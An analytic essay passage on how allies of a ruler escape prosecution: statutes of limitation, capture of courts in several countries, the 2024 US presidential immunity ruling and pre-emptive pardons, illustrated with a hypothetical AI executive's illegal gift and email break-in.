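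A later administration could restart some of the frozen cases, as Axios' *Dozens of companies get a pass from Trump administration, study finds* (2025) points out. It could not bring the same claims again against Coinbase, Kraken, Binance or the banks behind Zelle, because the agencies dropped those cases with prejudice. The judge also dismissed the charges against Adams with prejudice.

Time limits will end other cases. The CFPB has three years to sue after it discovers a violation, so its time to sue over violations it discovered in 2024 will run out before the next president takes office in January 2029. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties or to prosecute a federal crime, including an illegal campaign donation. If the AI executive made his gift in October of an election year and the politician served a single four-year term, the next administration would have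 about nine months to charge him. If the politician won a second term, or an ally succeeded him, the five years would run out while a friendly government was in office.

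## How long it took to neutralize courts and regulators

A time limit on prosecution helps an ally only if nobody charges him before it runs out, so he needs the ruler to gain control of the right bodies first. We can measure how long that takes from the day the ruler takes office to the day a body stops deciding against the government on matters the government cares about. Nobody announces that second date, and scholars disagree about when it came.

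Scholars date the takeover of Venezuela's courts differently. Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025), in *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization*, choose 1999, but they list others who emphasize an enabling law of 2000, the court-packing law of 2004, or the years 2015 to 2017, when the supreme court stopped even pretending to be independent. Depending on who is right, the takeover lasted anywhere from less than a year to about 18 years.

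Scholars disagree partly because some date the reform that let the ruler choose the judges, while others date the rulings that followed, which can come years later. *An Empirical Analysis of Judicial Transformation in Turkey* (Varol, Garoupa and Dalla Pellegrina, 2017) studied 200 Turkish Constitutional Court cases from 2007 to 2014. The judges became more conservative after a 2010 reform, but the outcomes of cases had not yet changed significantly. An ally cares about outcomes, so the dates below are for the step after which the institution seldom obstructed the ruler, as far as one can tell.

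| Body | Ruler took office | Decisive step | Months | Governing side's seats | What stayed independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela: supreme court | February 1999 | December 2004: assembly appoints 17 justices | 70 | Majority, under two thirds | Opposition legislators, until they boycotted the 2005 election |
| Hungary: constitutional court | May 2010 | March 2013: parliament overrides its rulings and limits its powers | 34 | 68% | Many ordinary judges |
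| Poland: Constitutional Tribunal | November 2015 | December 2016: loyal president takes over | 13 | 51% | Most ordinary judges |
| Turkey: judiciary | March 2003 | July 2016: mass dismissals | 160 | 58% | Very little |
| Ecuador: highest ordinary court | January 2007 | January 2012: 21 new judges take office | 60 | 48% | Few national bodies |
| El Salvador: constitutional judges and attorney general | June 2019 | May 2021: assembly replaces them all | 23 | 76% | Electoral tribunal and state auditor, at first |
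| United States: federal regulators | January 2025 | June 2026: Supreme Court lets the president dismiss commissioners | 17 | 53% of Senate, 51% of House | Federal Reserve, courts, states |

The American row shows a weaker form of control than the others. It shows when the president's power over regulators became secure, but regulators still acted against some of his large donors.

Ecuador's figure depends heavily on which court we count. Correa ran no candidates for Congress when he won the presidency in 2006. In March 2007 the electoral court removed 57 of the 100 members of Congress for trying to block his plan for a constituent assembly. The Constitutional Tribunal ordered most of them reinstated that April, and Congress, where substitutes now held the removed members' seats, dismissed all nine of the Tribunal's judges. If we counted that dismissal as the decisive step, Ecuador's figure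 would be three months.

Voters then gave Correa's movement 80 of the 130 seats in the constituent assembly, which suspended Congress. *The would-be autocrats' toolkit* (van Lit and van Ham, 2025) calls this method duplication, because the ruler creates a second institution that he controls and gives it the powers of the first. The ordinary courts, which try people for crimes, took longer to neutralize. In May 2011 voters narrowly approved a temporary council to overhaul them, and the new judges of the highest court took office in January 2012.

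### El Salvador: one evening in May 2021

When Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in June 2019, he had few supporters in the legislature. During 2020 the Constitutional Chamber, the five Supreme Court judges who review laws, ruled against about a dozen of his decrees and other measures. Bukele disobeyed several of these rulings and said in a national broadcast that a dictator would have had the judges shot. The attorney general, Raúl Melara, was investigating pandemic spending by two ministries and the government's secret negotiations with the MS-13 gang, according to Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*. WOLA (2021), a human rights group in Washington, says several cabinet ministers were also under investigation.

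Bukele's party, New Ideas, won the February 2021 legislative election by a landslide. When the new assembly met on 1 May, the party and its allies had 64 of the 84 seats, more than the two thirds needed to remove the judges. Two days before the assembly met, Bukele's inner circle was still debating whether to replace the attorney general immediately, and New Ideas deputies did not know the agenda the day before the session.

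The deputies accused the judges of obstructing the health ministry during the pandemic and removed them without letting them defend themselves. The constitution required the assembly to choose new judges from a list of 30 drawn up by a judicial council. Instead, the party's leader in the assembly read out five names that his own colleagues had not seen. After a five-minute recess, the majority approved all five, including an adviser to the presidency, with 64 votes each.

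The dismissed judges ruled that night that their removal was unconstitutional, and Bukele mocked them on social media. The assembly dismissed Melara too, supposedly because he belonged to an opposition party. Morales Iglesias (2021) gives the vote as 64 to 7, with 11 abstentions. Police escorted the new judges into the court before 11 p.m. and took control of the attorney general's office soon after midnight.

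Alvarado and colleagues report that Bukele's circle had also discussed replacing the electoral tribunal, the state auditor and the public defender, but the assembly did not replace them that day. Doing so was less urgent once he controlled the prosecutors and the judges who could strike down his laws. In September 2021 the new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term.

Bukele needed 23 months after taking office, longer than Poland's Law and Justice party. He spent nearly all of that time waiting for the votes, and once he had them the process took one evening.

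### Turkey: from a referendum to a purge

Erdoğan had governed Turkey for more than seven years when he put his court reform to a referendum on 12 September 2010. His party had about 60 per cent of the seats in parliament, enough to call a referendum but too few to amend the constitution without one. The Constitutional Court struck out parts of the package that July (Robert Schuman Foundation, 2010) but let the referendum go ahead. *Turkey after the Constitutional Referendum* (Cagaptay, 2010) reports that about 21.8 million of the 38.3 million people who voted said yes.

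The reform enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 17. It also reorganized the council that appoints, transfers and disciplines judges and prosecutors, and let them elect some of its members. The government said it was adopting European practice. According to the magazine MERIP (2010), opponents called it court-packing, but some also seemed anxious about losing their old dominance.

The new system did not protect Erdoğan's friends at first. In December 2013 two corruption investigations reached businesspeople and politicians close to him. He blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, a former ally with many supporters in the police and judiciary. *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence* (Garoupa and Spruk, 2024) describes how the government reassigned hundreds of judges and prosecutors and brought the council under the justice ministry. Prosecutors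 dropped the main case in October 2014, ten months after the first arrests. The government was still not fully in control. According to the blog I-CONnect, the first two rounds of that autumn's council elections went badly for it.

Then, on 15 July 2016, part of the army attempted a coup. The next day the council announced the removal of 2,745 judges, according to the Law Society's *Dismissal of 2,745 judges in Turkey*. The government had good reason to look for plotters, but it could hardly have investigated that many judges overnight. *Firing Bench-mates* (2017) suggests that officials had drawn up the lists of judges beforehand.

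Police also detained two members of the Constitutional Court. On 4 August their colleagues unanimously dismissed them, ruling that no evidence was needed because the judges shared the belief that the two had links to terrorists. The court later abandoned its precedents and refused to review emergency decrees. Over nine months the council dismissed 4,240 judges and prosecutors without giving individual reasons, citing the court's ruling each time. The Human Rights Foundation (2019) puts the losses at almost a third of the judiciary.

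### Larger samples and the missing failures

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks experts to score each country's institutions for each year. Its score for high-court independence reflects how often the court adopts the government's position regardless of the judges' own view of the case.

Garoupa and colleagues used V-Dem scores to compare Venezuela with 17 other Ibero-American countries between 1960 and 2021. They estimate that high-court independence fell by 71 per cent after Chávez's judicial emergency of 1999, and conclude the damage was immediate. However, V-Dem's experts scored 1999 many years later, when they knew what had happened since. The supreme court was still evenly divided in early 2004, so an ally of Chávez on trial before then could not have counted on its support.

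Garoupa and Spruk studied Turkey using a method called synthetic control. They built an artificial Turkey out of other Mediterranean countries, weighted so that its scores matched the real Turkey's before 2010, and treated the later gap as the effect of the 2010 reform. By 2021 the real Turkey was 0.9 standard deviations lower on high-court independence and 2.8 lower on freedom from judicial purges. They conclude that 2010 was the turning point and that a further referendum in 2017 made no discernible difference. But the gap includes the effects of the 2016 dismissals, which the reform alone did not cause. The artificial Turkey is also an odd comparison for some measures, such as purges, where the West Bank makes up 76 per cent of it.

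In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) examined the order in which checks weakened in all 69 episodes of democratic decline in V-Dem data from 1900 to 2021. Courts, legislatures and other official checks tended to weaken first and elections last. The order was much the same whether or not democracy survived, so an ally can't infer from an early attack on the courts that the ruler will succeed in ending democracy. But two other studies, cited by van Lit and van Ham, found that the media and civil society usually weaken first.

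A more serious problem is that these samples, like the table above, can leave out leaders who tried and failed. van Lit and van Ham studied 53 declines led by elected governments since 1990, and counted a decline only if a country's score for electoral democracy fell by more than 10 per cent. A leader who tried to pack a court and failed might not appear in their data. Suppose ten leaders try, four succeed within three years and six give up. Someone who saw only the successes would conclude that protection reliably arrives within three years, even though the allies of the other six leaders would not get it.

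van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, tries to correct for this by matching 50 episodes with similar countries where democracy did not decline. No single formal institution, including the judiciary, clearly prevented a decline from starting, but lower political polarization did. He warns that some of the countries that look resilient may never have faced a serious threat, like a driver without a seatbelt who has never had an accident.

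Researchers could count failed attempts to neutralize courts and regulators using the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED)*, which records 22,507 events in 152 countries between 2000 and 2023, including acts of resistance. But *When Do Courts Resist?*, a post from July 2026, points out that researchers have good measures of attacks on courts but no settled way to measure how well courts resist them.

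### What makes a takeover fast

A supermajority makes a takeover easier but not necessarily quicker. McGee's *Autocratic legalism* contrasts Orbán, who had a supermajority, with Law and Justice, which did not. Law and Justice controlled Poland's constitutional court after 13 months, while Orbán needed 34 months to control Hungary's. Orbán could wait for vacancies, whereas Law and Justice sped up the process by breaking the rules. Correa and Erdoğan, who also lacked the votes to change the constitution alone, used referendums.

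The ruler's legislators also have to obey him. In 1937 Roosevelt's party held more than three quarters of the US Senate, about the same share as Bukele's coalition had in El Salvador's assembly. Democratic senators still helped defeat Roosevelt's court-packing plan, whereas Bukele's deputies approved judges whose names they had only just heard. A divided opposition also helps the ruler. Corrales thinks Chávez got so far in seven years largely because his united party faced a divided opposition. When the opposition boycotted the 2005 election, Chávez's side won every seat in the assembly.

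A vacancy or an emergency can let a ruler neutralize the courts years sooner. In Poland, Law and Justice gained control of the Constitutional Tribunal when its president's term ended. In Turkey, the 2016 coup attempt let Erdoğan's government remove more judges in a day than it had in the previous five years.

Outside pressure slows a ruler only if someone can impose a decision on him before he has finished neutralizing the courts, as the European Court of Justice did over Poland's Supreme Court in 2018. In El Salvador, the UN's expert on judicial independence protested that the assembly had denied the judges due process (OHCHR 2021). The US secretary of state telephoned Bukele, who told his foreign critics that the matter was "none of your business".

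### Would the protection arrive in time?

The table probably overstates how long a ruler's ally has to wait for protection. He needs only one body to fail, and rulers often gained control of the prosecutors before the courts. Law and Justice put its justice minister in charge of every prosecutor in Poland four months after taking office, and Fidesz elected Polt chief prosecutor within about seven. A complicated fraud case usually takes much longer than that. Erdoğan's friends were safe even though the police had already arrested some of them, because the government replaced the people handling the case before it reached a verdict.

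A ruler can often disable the checks soon enough, as the second premise says, but an ally who breaks the law early can't be sure that his ruler will. An official who took a bribe over a pandemic contract in El Salvador in 2020 did so while Melara was investigating the government. If Bukele's party, New Ideas, had done badly in the next election, Melara could have carried on. An official who took the same bribe in June 2021 already knew that the party had chosen the attorney general.

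An AI executive who secretly gives computing time to a politician who has not yet won office takes an even bigger risk, because the politician may lose. If the executive makes the same gift when the politician runs for re-election, the politician may already have replaced the prosecutor and the election regulator.

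## Presidential immunity and the people who act with a president

Immunity bars prosecution of a person or an act whatever the evidence, so a ruler and his allies don't need a loyal prosecutor if they have it. Italy's parliament gave Silvio Berlusconi immunity while he was prime minister. Trump was out of office and awaiting trial when the US Supreme Court granted him immunity, and some of the people who had helped him then argued that his immunity should protect them too.

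### What the court decided

In August 2023 the special counsel Jack Smith, a federal prosecutor, charged Trump with four crimes over his attempt to overturn his defeat in the 2020 election. Trump replied that nobody could prosecute him for what he had done as president. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. United States* (2024), decided on 1 July, six of the nine justices partly agreed. They divided a president's acts into three kinds:

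- Core constitutional powers are those that belong to the president alone, such as pardoning people, vetoing bills and dismissing senior officials. His immunity for using them is absolute.
- Other official acts include anything not "manifestly or palpably" beyond his authority. His immunity for these is at least presumptive. To overcome it, prosecutors must show that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the authority and functions of the executive branch.
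- Unofficial acts carry no immunity.

When judges decide whether an act was official, they may not ask why the president did it. They also may not call it unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a law that applies to everyone. An order to drop a fraud case is therefore official whether the president thinks the evidence is weak or wants to help a friend.

The majority held that Trump was absolutely immune for pressing the acting attorney general to open what Smith called sham investigations, because only the executive branch decides whom to investigate and prosecute. He was presumptively immune for urging Vice President Mike Pence to reject some states' electoral votes. The justices left the trial court to decide whether he was immune for his dealings with the fake electors, Republicans in seven states Trump had lost who signed certificates declaring themselves the states' true electors,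 though they noted that a president has no direct role in appointing electors.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a president who worked under "a pall of potential prosecution" would be too cautious. The court had protected presidents from lawsuits for damages since 1982, and he thought the threat of prison was a far greater deterrent than having to pay. The majority thus assumed that criminal liability influences presidents, and worried that it would deter them from lawful decisions as well as crimes.

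Dissenting in *Trump v. United States*, Sotomayor (2024) pointed out that nothing in the Constitution's text gives former presidents immunity from prosecution. She listed acts she thought a president could now commit without fear of prosecution, including ordering the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a rival, organizing a military coup and selling a pardon. Roberts called this "fear mongering" but did not rebut her examples individually.

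### The limit on evidence

The majority also ruled that prosecutors may not use a president's immune official acts as evidence, even when they charge him only with unofficial acts. Justice Barrett joined most of the decision but not this part. Her concern was bribery cases, where a jury can hardly understand the payment without hearing what the president did in return. She wrote, in a passage Just Security quotes, "The Constitution does not require blinding juries to the circumstances."

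Roberts answered her in a footnote that prosecutors may use the public record to show that the president performed the act, and may present evidence of what he demanded or accepted for it. But they may not use testimony or private records from him or his advisers to examine the act itself. Roberts therefore seems to think a president could still stand trial for taking a bribe, which makes Sotomayor's example of the sold pardon less certain than her other two.

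The evidence rule may still undo the only criminal conviction of a US president. In May 2024 a New York jury convicted Trump on 34 counts of falsifying business records to hide a $130,000 payment to Stormy Daniels, an adult film performer who said she had an affair with him, which he denies. He received no punishment. His lawyers argue that the jury heard evidence of his official acts. The trial judge disagreed, but on 23 November 2026 a federal appeals court revived Trump's attempt to move the case to federal court, where he could argue that immunity voids the verdict. Sisak (2026), in *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path*, reports that the ruling also halted his state court appeal. The judges have not yet decided whether he is right about immunity.

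### Does immunity cover officials?

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith, Zachary Price and Thomas Schmidt think that officials who carry out a president's criminal orders remain liable. If so, the ruling matters less than it seems, because a president can do little alone. One of Goldsmith's examples is from 2004, when the Justice Department concluded that parts of a secret wiretapping programme were illegal. President George W. Bush wanted to continue, but the White House gave way after senior officials threatened to resign, many because they feared prosecution. Threats to resign also stopped Trump from making a loyal official, Jeffrey Clark, acting attorney general in January 2021, according to KRDO's *The Supreme Court gave presidents immunity*. Officials may also resign on principle, so these episodes don't show how much the fear of prosecution contributed.

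Morrison (2025), in *All the President's Men*, argues that this view is wrong about core powers, because an official who exercises such a power on the president's orders is using the president's authority, not his own. If Congress can't forbid the president to order a sham prosecution, it can't forbid a prosecutor to bring one for him. Morrison dislikes this result and suggests ways to limit it, but he thinks it follows if the court meant what it wrote.

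Squires (2025), in *Writing a Rule for the Aegis*, expects the protection to spread further, because fear of prosecution may make officials as hesitant as it would make a president. The Supreme Court set a precedent in 1982, when it gave presidents absolute immunity from damages and, on the same day, gave their aides a weaker version. Squires predicts that judges may now invent a "qualified criminal immunity", though he hopes they won't. It would protect officials unless they broke a clearly established criminal law.

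Morrison's argument is hard to rebut for core powers. Squires's prediction is less certain, since the majority repeatedly stressed that the president's position is unique. Clark made a similar argument when the Washington bar brought disciplinary charges against him over his part in the 2020 effort. In August 2024 a hearing committee rejected it because the Supreme Court had written only about the president. The committee added that immunity from prosecution would not entitle Clark to practise law without following the profession's rules. When Squires wrote, no federal court had decided whether officials share the president's criminal immunity.

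### A private executive who conspires with a president

Neither argument helps private people much, because they hold no office and exercise none of the president's powers. Even Trump's lawyer seemed to concede at the Supreme Court that private people who helped organize the fake electors had engaged in at least some private conduct. Squires concludes that a president who plans a crime now has every reason to use officials instead of private helpers.

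Suppose the politician who received the AI executive's secret gift has become president. At a White House meeting, he asks the executive to use an unreleased model to break into opposition lawmakers' email accounts, supposedly to look for foreign spies. The executive agrees. The president may be immune from prosecution if the courts treat his request as an official act, but his immunity does not cover the executive.

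The evidence rule might still help the executive. The chief of staff heard the request, but prosecutors might not be able to use her testimony against the president. Squires thinks the same limit would presumably apply at an official's trial, and a defence lawyer would certainly ask for it at the executive's. The limit would most weaken a conspiracy charge, which requires proof of the agreement. Prosecutors could avoid much of the problem by charging the executive with the break-in itself, using the company's access logs and its engineers' testimony. They wouldn't have to prove why the president wanted the emails.

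The executive would be much safer if the president told the Justice Department not to investigate or prosecute him. Under the 2024 ruling, the president has exclusive authority over federal investigations and prosecutions, so a later government could not charge the president for giving that order, even if he gave it to protect his accomplice. But the order would not bind the next president's prosecutors, and state prosecutors could ignore it from the start.

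If prosecutors did charge the executive, he might argue that he had relied on the president's authority. That defence has occasionally worked for people outside government. In 1971 a group of men working for Howard Hunt, a consultant to President Nixon's White House, broke into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Ellsberg had leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War. An appeals court overturned two of the burglars' convictions in 1976, because the jury should have considered whether they had reasonably believed that Hunt could authorize the break-in.

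An executive with a legal department would find it harder to claim he reasonably believed the president had the authority, especially if he had asked for nothing in writing. A signed contract and a Justice Department opinion approving the work would help him. The defence would be almost useless for his original donation, because a candidate has no official power to authorize an illegal one.

Michael Cohen, Trump's personal lawyer, committed much the same offence. He made the payment to Daniels shortly before the 2016 election, and federal prosecutors treated it as an illegal campaign contribution. In 2018, while Trump was president, Cohen pleaded guilty to this and other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. He had turned against Trump by then, so we can't tell from his case what would have happened if he had stayed loyal.

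### What happened to the people who helped in 2020

Smith's indictment described six co-conspirators without naming or charging them. Journalists quickly identified most of them, including Clark and the former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, who had been one of Trump's lawyers. After the Supreme Court ruled, Smith filed a new indictment that dropped Clark and the allegations about the Justice Department but kept the other five co-conspirators, who had all been private citizens.

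Smith dropped the case in November 2024, after Trump had won the election, because the Justice Department does not prosecute sitting presidents. That policy did not protect the co-conspirators. Smith wrote in his final report that he had provisionally concluded the evidence could justify charging some of them, but he ran out of time. Trump's Justice Department did not charge them, and in November 2025 he pardoned dozens of people involved in the effort. The private helpers escaped federal punishment even though the court had given them no immunity.

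Some of the people Trump pardoned also faced state charges, which the pardons did not cover. In August 2023, prosecutors in Georgia charged Trump and 18 others with racketeering, including Mark Meadows, his former chief of staff. Meadows tried to move his case to federal court to claim immunity there. A federal appeals court refused that December, ruling that only current officials could move their cases, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in November 2024. He also tried to move a case in Arizona but missed the deadline.

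Three of Georgia's fake electors also failed to move their cases to federal court. But one of the appeal judges, Britt Grant, wrote that the Supreme Court's concern that the threat of future litigation could distort officials' decisions gave "additional support" to protecting them after they leave office. Squires expects other judges to adopt her reasoning.

Four of the Georgia defendants pleaded guilty in 2023 and avoided prison. In December 2024 a state appeals court disqualified the district attorney, Fani Willis, because of her relationship with a lawyer she had hired to run the case. The prosecutor who replaced her dropped the remaining charges in November 2025. He argued that the plan originated in Washington and that the case belonged to federal authorities, who by then answered to Trump.

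In April 2024 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced charges against 18 people, including Giuliani, Meadows and 11 fake electors. Three had resolved their cases by June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Arizona moves to dismiss 2020 election case to secure new indictment*. A judge ruled in 2025 that prosecutors should have shown the grand jury the Electoral Count Act, an 1887 law on how Congress handles rival slates of electors, and Mayes failed to get the decision reversed. In August 2026 the judge dismissed the case against the other 15 but let prosecutors try again. Gomez (2026), in *Judge dismisses Arizona fake electors case but leaves door open*, notes that a new case depended on whether Mayes won re-election that November, because her Republican opponent was unlikely to bring one.

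Judges in Michigan and Nevada found too little evidence that the electors had meant to deceive anyone. The Michigan judge, whom a Democratic governor had first appointed, said in September 2025 that the defendants "sincerely believed" there had been serious irregularities, Michigan Public reported. In August 2026 a Nevada judge dismissed the case against six Republicans, partly because they had said openly what they were doing and why. They had broadcast their signing ceremony online. Nevada's attorney general planned to appeal, according to ABC News' *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate* (2026).

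The Wisconsin case was still under way that August. The state's attorney general had filed it in June 2024, when Biden was president and similar prosecutions were in progress in four other states, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Alleged Wisconsin fake elector accomplices to be arraigned* (2026). The defendants are three alleged planners, the lawyers James Troupis and Kenneth Chesebro and the campaign aide Mike Roman. They face 11 felony forgery charges and pleaded not guilty in June 2026, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Former Trump attorneys, aide plead not guilty in Wisconsin fake elector case* (2026).

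No judge dismissed any of these state cases on the ground that private helpers shared the president's immunity. Most collapsed because of prosecutors' mistakes or weak evidence of intent, in courts that Trump did not control, so an ally can't count on the same luck. Acting in public also helped the Nevada defendants, but an executive who hides a gift or breaks into email accounts could not point to similar openness.

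Still, nearly six years after the election, no court had sent anyone to prison for the fake-elector plan. Giuliani faced heavier penalties outside the criminal courts. New York disbarred him in 2024, and a jury had already ordered him to pay $148 million to two Georgia election workers he had falsely accused of fraud.

| Shield | President | Official | Private ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute immunity for core powers | Yes | Disputed; Morrison thinks the ruling implies it | No |
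| Presumptive immunity for other official acts | Yes, unless prosecutors rebut it | Disputed; Squires expects a weaker version | No |
| Limit on using official acts as evidence | Yes, with exceptions for the public record and bribes | Probably, if the proof depends on the president's orders | Unsettled; most useful against a conspiracy charge |
| Justice Department's refusal to charge | Yes, while he is in office | Federal crimes only, and a later government can reconsider | Federal crimes only, and a later government can reconsider |
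| Reliance on official authority | Seldom needed | Sometimes, especially with written legal advice | Sometimes, if his belief in that authority was reasonable |
| Moving a state case to federal court | Possibly; Trump's request is pending | Possibly while in office; Meadows failed as a former official | Only if he was acting under a federal officer |

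## Pardons granted before conviction

The private citizens who helped Trump in 2020 had no immunity, but he could pardon them as easily as he could pardon officials. A pre-emptive pardon comes before conviction, often before any charge, so no jury reaches a verdict.

### What a US pardon covers

In 1865 President Andrew Johnson pardoned Augustus Garland, an Arkansas lawyer who had sat in the Confederate Congress, although no court had convicted him. A new statute barred former Confederates from practising in federal courts, but the Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Garland* (1866) that the pardon exempted him. The justices wrote that a president can pardon an offence "at any time after its commission", whether or not legal proceedings have begun (quoted in Scoggin 2020, *Can a president grant pardons before the recipient is actually charged*).

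But a pardon can only cover crimes that have already been committed. Chan Robles' *Pardons and Reprieves* explains that a president who could pardon future crimes could in effect suspend the law, and that King James II of England lost his throne largely because he claimed that power. The AI executive therefore can't get a pardon for his secret gift before he makes it. If he keeps supplying computing time after the date of the pardon, he needs another pardon to cover it.

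The Constitution also limits the pardon power to offences against the United States, which leaves out state crimes, and it does not let a president stop an impeachment. Most private lawsuits can also continue after a pardon. In 1925 the U.S. Supreme Court said that a president can pardon a punishment for defying a court, but not a penalty meant to secure another party's rights. If a judge ordered the company executive to give a rival customer the capacity he had promised, the judge could still fine him until he complied, even if he had been pardoned.

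### Confession, secrecy and bribery

George Burdick, a newspaper editor, refused to tell a grand jury who had leaked him information about customs fraud, saying the answer might incriminate him. President Woodrow Wilson sent him a pardon to remove that excuse. Burdick turned it down, and in 1915 the Supreme Court upheld his right to do so, as Protect Democracy's *Checking the pardon power* notes. The justices remarked that accepting a pardon amounts to a confession, a quotation Gerald Ford carried with him after he pardoned Richard Nixon. The remark's legal force is unclear, according to FinChannel, and in 2021 a federal appeals court declined to treat acceptance as a legal confession.

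The consequence Wilson wanted, compelled testimony, matters more to an ally. Someone who no longer risks prosecution can't refuse to testify on the ground that he might incriminate himself. A president who pardons an accomplice may therefore create a witness against himself, unless the accomplice can still stay silent because he could face state charges.

Courts have not settled whether a pardon must name the offences it covers. In the 1850s the U.S. Supreme Court noted that English law had long recognized both general and specific pardons. The legal scholar Aaron Rappaport argues that the framers nevertheless expected a pardon to specify the crimes. If he is right, an ally whose crime is still secret would have to reveal it to be sure that a pardon covered it.

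It is also unclear whether a president can pardon himself. None has tried, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Four days before Nixon resigned, the Justice Department concluded that a president could not, because nobody may be the judge in his own case. IANS's *Trump plans sweeping pardons before exit* (2026) reports that Trump said in November 2026 that he had the power but did not expect to use it. This uncertainty matters little to a president's allies, since pardoning them does not require a self-pardon.

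Promising a pardon can be a crime. At Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788, George Mason objected that a president might pardon crimes he had himself advised, and James Madison replied that Congress could impeach him. At his 2019 confirmation hearing to be Trump's attorney general, William Barr agreed that it would be a crime for a president to trade a pardon for someone's promise not to incriminate him. The 2024 immunity ruling may protect a president who does this, but not the recipient, who may be guilty of bribery if he paid for the pardon, or of conspiracy if he broke the law in return for the promise of one.

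It is difficult to prove that a pardon was given in exchange for a bribe. On his last day in office in January 2001, Bill Clinton pardoned Marc Rich, a commodities trader who had stayed abroad since prosecutors charged him in 1983 with tax evasion and illegal oil deals with Iran. Rich's former wife had given large sums to the Democrats and to Clinton's presidential library. Federal prosecutors investigated the pardon for several years and charged nobody. A president could also word a pardon so that it covers the bribe given for it, and no court has decided whether that would be valid.

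### From Nixon to Biden

Ford pardoned Nixon on 8 September 1974, a month after Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal. No prosecutor had charged him. The pardon covered every federal offence he "has committed or may have committed" as president. Ford argued that a trial would take a year or more and keep the country divided. Ford's popularity fell sharply, and he narrowly lost the 1976 election.

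Nixon refused to pardon two of his closest aides, H.R. Haldeman and John Ehrlichman, when they asked him just before he resigned. A jury convicted both of them, along with the former attorney general John Mitchell, and each spent about a year and a half in prison. In December 1992, by contrast, President George H.W. Bush, who had just lost re-election, pardoned the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger 12 days before Weinberger was due to stand trial over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran.

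Joe Biden went further. He had repeatedly promised not to pardon his son Hunter, who was awaiting sentencing for gun and tax offences, but on 1 December 2024 he pardoned him for those offences and any other federal crimes he might have committed since the start of 2014. On 20 January 2025, hours before Trump took office, Biden issued pre-emptive pardons to five other relatives, the scientist Anthony Fauci, General Mark Milley, and the members of Congress who had investigated the Capitol riot.

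Biden said he feared "unjustified and politically motivated prosecutions", and added that investigations can ruin innocent people's lives and finances. His fear was reasonable, given that Trump had threatened several of the people Biden pardoned. But a pardon for an innocent critic of the next president is worded much like one for a guilty friend of the current president, and both prevent a trial that might show whether the recipient is guilty. Biden's pardons also set a precedent that Trump often cites.

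### Trump's pardons and promises

On the first day of his second term, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people who took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. A president can be this generous to his supporters, but they may have to wait a long time. Trump left office two weeks after the riot without pardoning any of them for it, and some spent years in prison before he returned. If he had lost in 2024, they would probably have served their full sentences.

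Trump's November 2025 pardon for the effort to overturn the 2020 election named 77 people, including Giuliani, Meadows and Clark. It also covered unnamed participants but expressly excluded Trump. None of the 77 faced federal charges over the effort at the time, and the usual five-year limit for bringing charges was about to expire for most of what they had done, so the pardon gave them little extra protection.

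A pardon promised in advance would be more useful to someone deciding whether to break the law, and Trump has come close to promising his staff one. In October 2026 *Time* asked whether he would pardon officials pre-emptively if Democrats tried to investigate them. He replied, "Yeah, sure I'd do that," according to The News International's *Trump open to preemptive pardons for administration officials* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump's '200 feet' pardon pledge tees up clash as charges eyed* (2026) reports that he has also promised to pardon anyone who came "within 200 feet" of the Oval Office. By November he had extended the distance to a thousand miles.

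Some of Trump's talk about pardons is a joke. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April that he was considering broad pardons, his press secretary said the newspaper should learn to take a joke, though she added that his pardon power was absolute. Radcliffe's *Trump Renews Talks of Pardoning White House Staff* describes him telling an aide, Margo Martin, that she was "not going to have to worry about it". An official who has heard this several times has good reason to expect a pardon, but an AI company executive has less, because Trump has mostly been talking about people who work for him.

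### Clemency for businesspeople

Changpeng Zhao, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering and served four months in prison. Trump pardoned him in October 2025, too late to spare him the prison time. By then, Binance had helped the Trump family's crypto business by accepting a $2 billion investment paid in that business's digital currency. The White House said Zhao was a victim of Biden's war on crypto.

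A jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he was free during his appeal when Trump pardoned him in March 2025. He and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to support Trump's campaign. The pardon also ended prosecutors' attempt to make him pay about $680 million in restitution.

Trump has also granted clemency to companies, which no other modern president has done. By July 2026, it had spared nine companies, including the crypto exchange BitMEX, nearly $200 million in fines, according to 中财网's *特朗普罕见为企业颁赦免 近2亿美元罚款全免* (2026). An AI company could therefore hope for a pardon too.

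House Judiciary Democrats estimate in a staff report (2026) that Trump's second-term clemency has cost victims and the public nearly $1.7 billion in restitution and fines. They say his first-term pardons usually left such debts in place. The report is openly partisan, and some of the debtors might never have been able to pay. But CBS News' *Paid brokers tout ties to Trump's orbit to lobby for presidential pardons* gives some support to the report's claim that people seeking clemency pay for access.

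Not every recipient was rich or well connected. In July 2026 Trump pardoned nine people convicted in Clean Air Act cases (Williams, *Trump pardons 11, including defendants convicted of Clean Air Act violations*, 2026). More such defendants were among the 63 people who received clemency on 3 December (ABC News, *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals*, 2026). These pardons fit his general opposition to Biden's environmental enforcement. Some famous applicants get nothing. In January 2026 Trump said he did not plan to pardon Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, who is serving 25 years for fraud. Nobody publishes a list of the well-connected people whose requests failed, so we can't estimate an ally's chances of a pardon from the successful requests alone.

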